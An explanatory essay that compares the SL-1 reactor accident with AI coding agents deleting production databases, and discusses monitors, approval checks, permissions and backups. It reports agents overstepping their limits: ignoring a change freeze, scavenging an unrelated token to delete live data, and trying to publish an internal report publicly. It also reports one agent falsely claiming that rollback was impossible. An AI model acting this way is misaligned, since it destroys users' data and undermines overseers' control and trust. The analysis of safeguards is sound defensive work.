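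A reactor is critical when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. Most of the neutrons that keep the reaction going appear immediately, but about 0.7% of them emerge later, typically after several seconds. As long as the reactor depends on these late neutrons, its power changes slowly enough for people and machinery to follow. SL-1 became critical with the central rod at 16.7 inches. At 20 inches it had an excess of about 2.4%, more than three times what it needed to do without the late neutrons. Its power then grew as

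*P*(*t*) = *P*₀e^(*t*/4)

with *t* in milliseconds, which means that it more than doubled every 3 milliseconds.

Power peaked at about 19 gigawatts. Steam then formed around the fuel and ended the surge, but boiling began about 3 milliseconds after the fuel's surface was hot enough for it. The steam drove a column of water 7 feet (2.1 metres) tall into the lid at about 160 feet per second (49 m/s). The impact pressure reached about 10,000 pounds per square inch, and the whole vessel jumped 9 feet (2.7 metres), shearing off its pipes. General Electric estimated that two to four seconds passed between the rod's first movement and the moment the vessel fell back. The vessel must have been in the air for about one and a half of those seconds.

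By the formula above, the power peaked 39 milliseconds after it reached 1 megawatt. If a monitor had released a shutdown rod the instant the power reached that level, the rod would have fallen less than 8 millimetres under gravity before the peak. SL-1's other rods were already down, and the central one would have had to fall 84 millimetres before the reactor stopped being critical.

General Electric's *Additional Analysis of the SL-1 Excursion* (1962) concludes that no warning could have reached the crew in time, and that an operator at the control console, which was unattended that night, probably could not have prevented the accident either. It still recommends an alarm for maintenance work, because the reaction may build up gradually before a surge, as it may have done at SL-1.

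A monitor that measured the rod's position would have had longer to react, perhaps a second or two while the rod was rising. But it would have needed a device strong enough to hold the rod against a man pulling on it. Such a device could stay locked throughout the maintenance work, with no monitor to trigger it.

### Inherent safety

General Electric's first recommendation was to design reactor cores so that moving one control mechanism could not make the reactor critical while all the others were holding the reaction down. AEC commissioner Robert Wilson had already promised this for future designs, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* (2024). General Electric also recommended mechanical restraints on moving rods by hand, though it accepted that nobody could realistically rule out such movements over a reactor's whole life.

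In a core that follows the rule, the chain reaction still dies away if someone pulls any one rod all the way out. An accident requires a second rod to move as well. The state with one rod out is now a warning state that instruments can detect and the crew can correct, so the direct transition has become a two-step path. The protection against a single mistake doesn't depend on a sensor, a fast computer or an attentive crew.

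Engineers call this approach inherent safety. Its best-known advocate was the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, who argued from the 1970s onwards that designers of chemical plants should try to remove a hazard before they add equipment to control it. A plant might store less of a flammable liquid, for example, or use one that does not burn. This makes the plant less dependent on alarms and valves, which can fail.

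Some of General Electric's other suggestions would have made the accident less severe without anyone having to react. The water in SL-1 was 90 to 100°F (32 to 38°C). If it had been close to boiling, steam would have formed sooner and the peak power would probably have been about a tenth as high. If the vessel had been full to the lid, the water would have had no room to gain speed, and the vessel would probably not have jumped.

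Under the one-rod rule, designers have to spread control over more rods or weaker ones, which is harder in a small plant. General Electric allowed exceptions where no reasonable alternative existed, provided the designers justified them and prepared special procedures. The AEC also tightened procedures at existing reactors. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the AEC modified some licences and required qualified supervision of maintenance. A supervisor beside SL-1 could have helped only by stopping the rod lift before it went too far.

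SL-1 was widely thought to be the first accident caused by pulling out a control rod by hand, but *Accidents and Destructive Tests*, a reactor-safety text, counts it as the third on record. According to the text, such accidents recurred partly because nobody had written down the lesson.

### Three deleted databases

An AI coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands, often with nobody checking each step. If it has access to a company's production database, which holds the live data customers rely on, it may be able to delete that data with one command.

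In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change first (SFist, 2025). These safeguards were apparently only text for the model to read, since the deletion command ran anyway.

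The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback could not restore the data. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback covering database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data. The AI Incident Database lists the false report as a cause of delay. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent.

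A loss in February 2026 involved a more careful user. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers according to a "state file" listing what exists. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's own post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, shows how the mistake grew:

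1. The new laptop had no state file, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began to create duplicates of the servers.
2. Grigorev noticed, stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old state file over from his previous computer. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked it and put it in place of the current one.
4. The agent proposed a "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. This seemed a sensible way to remove the duplicates, so Grigorev let it run.

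The state file now listed the real infrastructure. The command deleted a course platform with two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

The third case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It searched for other credentials and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to send one request to Railway, the company hosting the database, to delete a storage volume that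 held the production data. The deletion took nine seconds, and rental firms spent the next morning serving customers whose bookings had vanished.

| Case | Time from command to loss | Check in place | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Not published | Written instructions to change nothing | User recovered the data |
| Grigorev, February 2026 | Not published | Owner following the agent's work | AWS restored a hidden copy after 24 hours |
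| PocketOS, April 2026 | 9 seconds | Written rules for the agent | Railway recovered the data after more than 30 hours |

Lemkin and Crane each asked their agent to explain itself and received a confession. These confessions are weak evidence about causes, because a language model can give a plausible account of its reasons whether or not it is true. They do show that the model could quote the rules after the event. Crane reasonably concludes that written rules are only advice to a model, and that enforcement has to happen where the command is carried out.

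### Could a monitor have stopped the deletions?

PocketOS lacked a way to stop the deletion, rather than the time to do so. Nine seconds is far longer than the SL-1 accident allowed, and a computer can read a command in much less. But once Railway's servers had accepted the request, halting the agent would have achieved nothing, because Railway offered no way to cancel the deletion.

Grigorev's case was mainly a problem of observation, because the command "terraform destroy" looks the same whichever state file is in place. It would have been harmless with a file that listed only the duplicates. A monitor that read only the command would have missed the danger, as Grigorev did, but one that also listed the file's contents could have warned him that he was about to delete a production database.

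Some deletions are slow enough for a monitor to interrupt. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that removed about 55,550 files in a little over 100 seconds, including 48,218 live files it should have left alone. The story rests on a single Reddit post that has since disappeared. If the figures are right, the agent deleted roughly 550 files a second, and a monitor that halted it within two seconds would have limited the loss to about 1,100 files.

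A person who sees an irreversible action begin is usually too slow to stop it. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot watched an agent start to delete a 700 GB home directory while it was testing a safeguard against such deletions. He stopped the process too late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, but he recovered most of the data from other copies.

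The databases in the table were all recovered too, so these accidents were strictly outages rather than permanent losses. But Grigorev and Crane did not know at the time that a usable copy existed, and they recovered their data only because the hosting company had kept one that neither they nor their agents could reach.

### Holding each action until it is approved

A monitor that reads an agent's actions after they run has zero coverage of an action that does all its harm at once, so these accidents count toward the accident floor. If the system instead holds each action until a person or a program approves it, the waiting period becomes a warning state, and coverage depends on how well the reviewer judges the action.

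Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands one by one. They approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not alarming in itself. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they do object when they have something substantial to read. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off altogether.

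To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, a language model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

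Requiring approval from both the automatic check and the testers would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that deceived the automatic check, so their overall rate would have overstated how much they would add.

The experiment probably understates how carefully developers review commands on their own systems, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command would not harm them. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the alternative it wanted to replace. Its data from real use also shows less harm with the automatic check. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. These figures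 are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The automatic check works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic published the error rates for both:

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 |
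|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. It cuts the false alarm rate from 8.5%, or about one needless block in every 12 actions, to 0.4%, or one in every 250. A blocked agent usually just tries another way. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

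In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The PocketOS case would have been easier than Grigorev's, because the check is meant to block agents from searching for credentials that the user never offered. But Grigorev had asked for a deletion. The check reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so it would have had to infer from the unpacking command that the state file had changed.

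Few figures are available for the delay an automatic check adds. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that the check may have a small effect on cost and response time. Waiting for a person can take much longer, because an agent that asks a question at midnight may wait until morning for an answer. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, users of the automatic check completed about 25% more code changes, but this may be partly because keen users switched it on first. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

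### Permissions, delays and backups

An agent cannot delete a database that its credentials do not cover, whatever it misunderstands. Limited permissions are the closest thing in software to the one-rod rule, because they make the harmful action impossible, so no monitor has to stop it. The PocketOS token was meant only for managing web addresses, yet it could delete production data. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens were available but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

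Restrictions take work to maintain. For example, Anthropic says somebody has to configure each new ability in a sandbox, which confines an agent to an isolated part of a computer. When a restriction blocks ordinary work, people are also tempted to grant broad access again, which seems to be how many tokens end up with too much access.

Railway's main remedy was to delay deletions requested through its programming interface. These used to take effect at once, although customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to change their minds. Abdelwahab reports that the interface now waits 48 hours too. The volume spends that time in a warning state, and the customer can intervene by pressing an undo button, so even slow monitoring is useful again. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, which was far too late in April but would now leave almost two days to reverse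 it.

The delay has to cover the backups too. Crane believed the deletion had destroyed them, and his newest other copy was three months old. Railway says it had separate copies off site all along and that the backups had only become invisible to the customer. It has since extended the delay to backups.

To see how much such layers can add, suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands a day and one in 100,000 would destroy live data. Without any protection, the company loses data about every 100 days. A check that blocks 89% of these commands extends the interval to about two and a half years. If people also notice and reverse 19 out of 20 of the remaining deletions within the 48 hours, it becomes about 50 years. This estimate assumes that the layers fail independently, which may be too optimistic. A deletion that looks authorised is more likely to pass the check and less likely to be noticed afterwards,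 especially if it removes an archive that nobody opens for months.

Backups are the last layer of protection. Grigorev's old ones disappeared because Terraform managed them together with the database. He now keeps copies outside Terraform, and every night a program restores the latest one to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He also switched on deletion protection, but notes that a command can switch it off. An agent with permission to do that could then delete the database. Even a good backup lacks any changes made after it. If the nightly copy is made at 2 a.m. and the database is deleted at 11 p.m., up to 21 hours of work is lost.

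Crane proposes that every destructive request require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his examples, typing the name of the volume, would not work, because an agent that knows the name can type it. An approval sent to the owner's phone would work as long as the agent has no access to the phone. These requests would have to be rare, because owners who received them often would soon approve them as automatically as Anthropic's testers did.

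Protections that rely on recovery do not help when the harm lies in releasing something. Inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt before it ran. If the report had gone out, the company could have deleted the page within seconds but could not have taken the report back from anyone who had already copied it.
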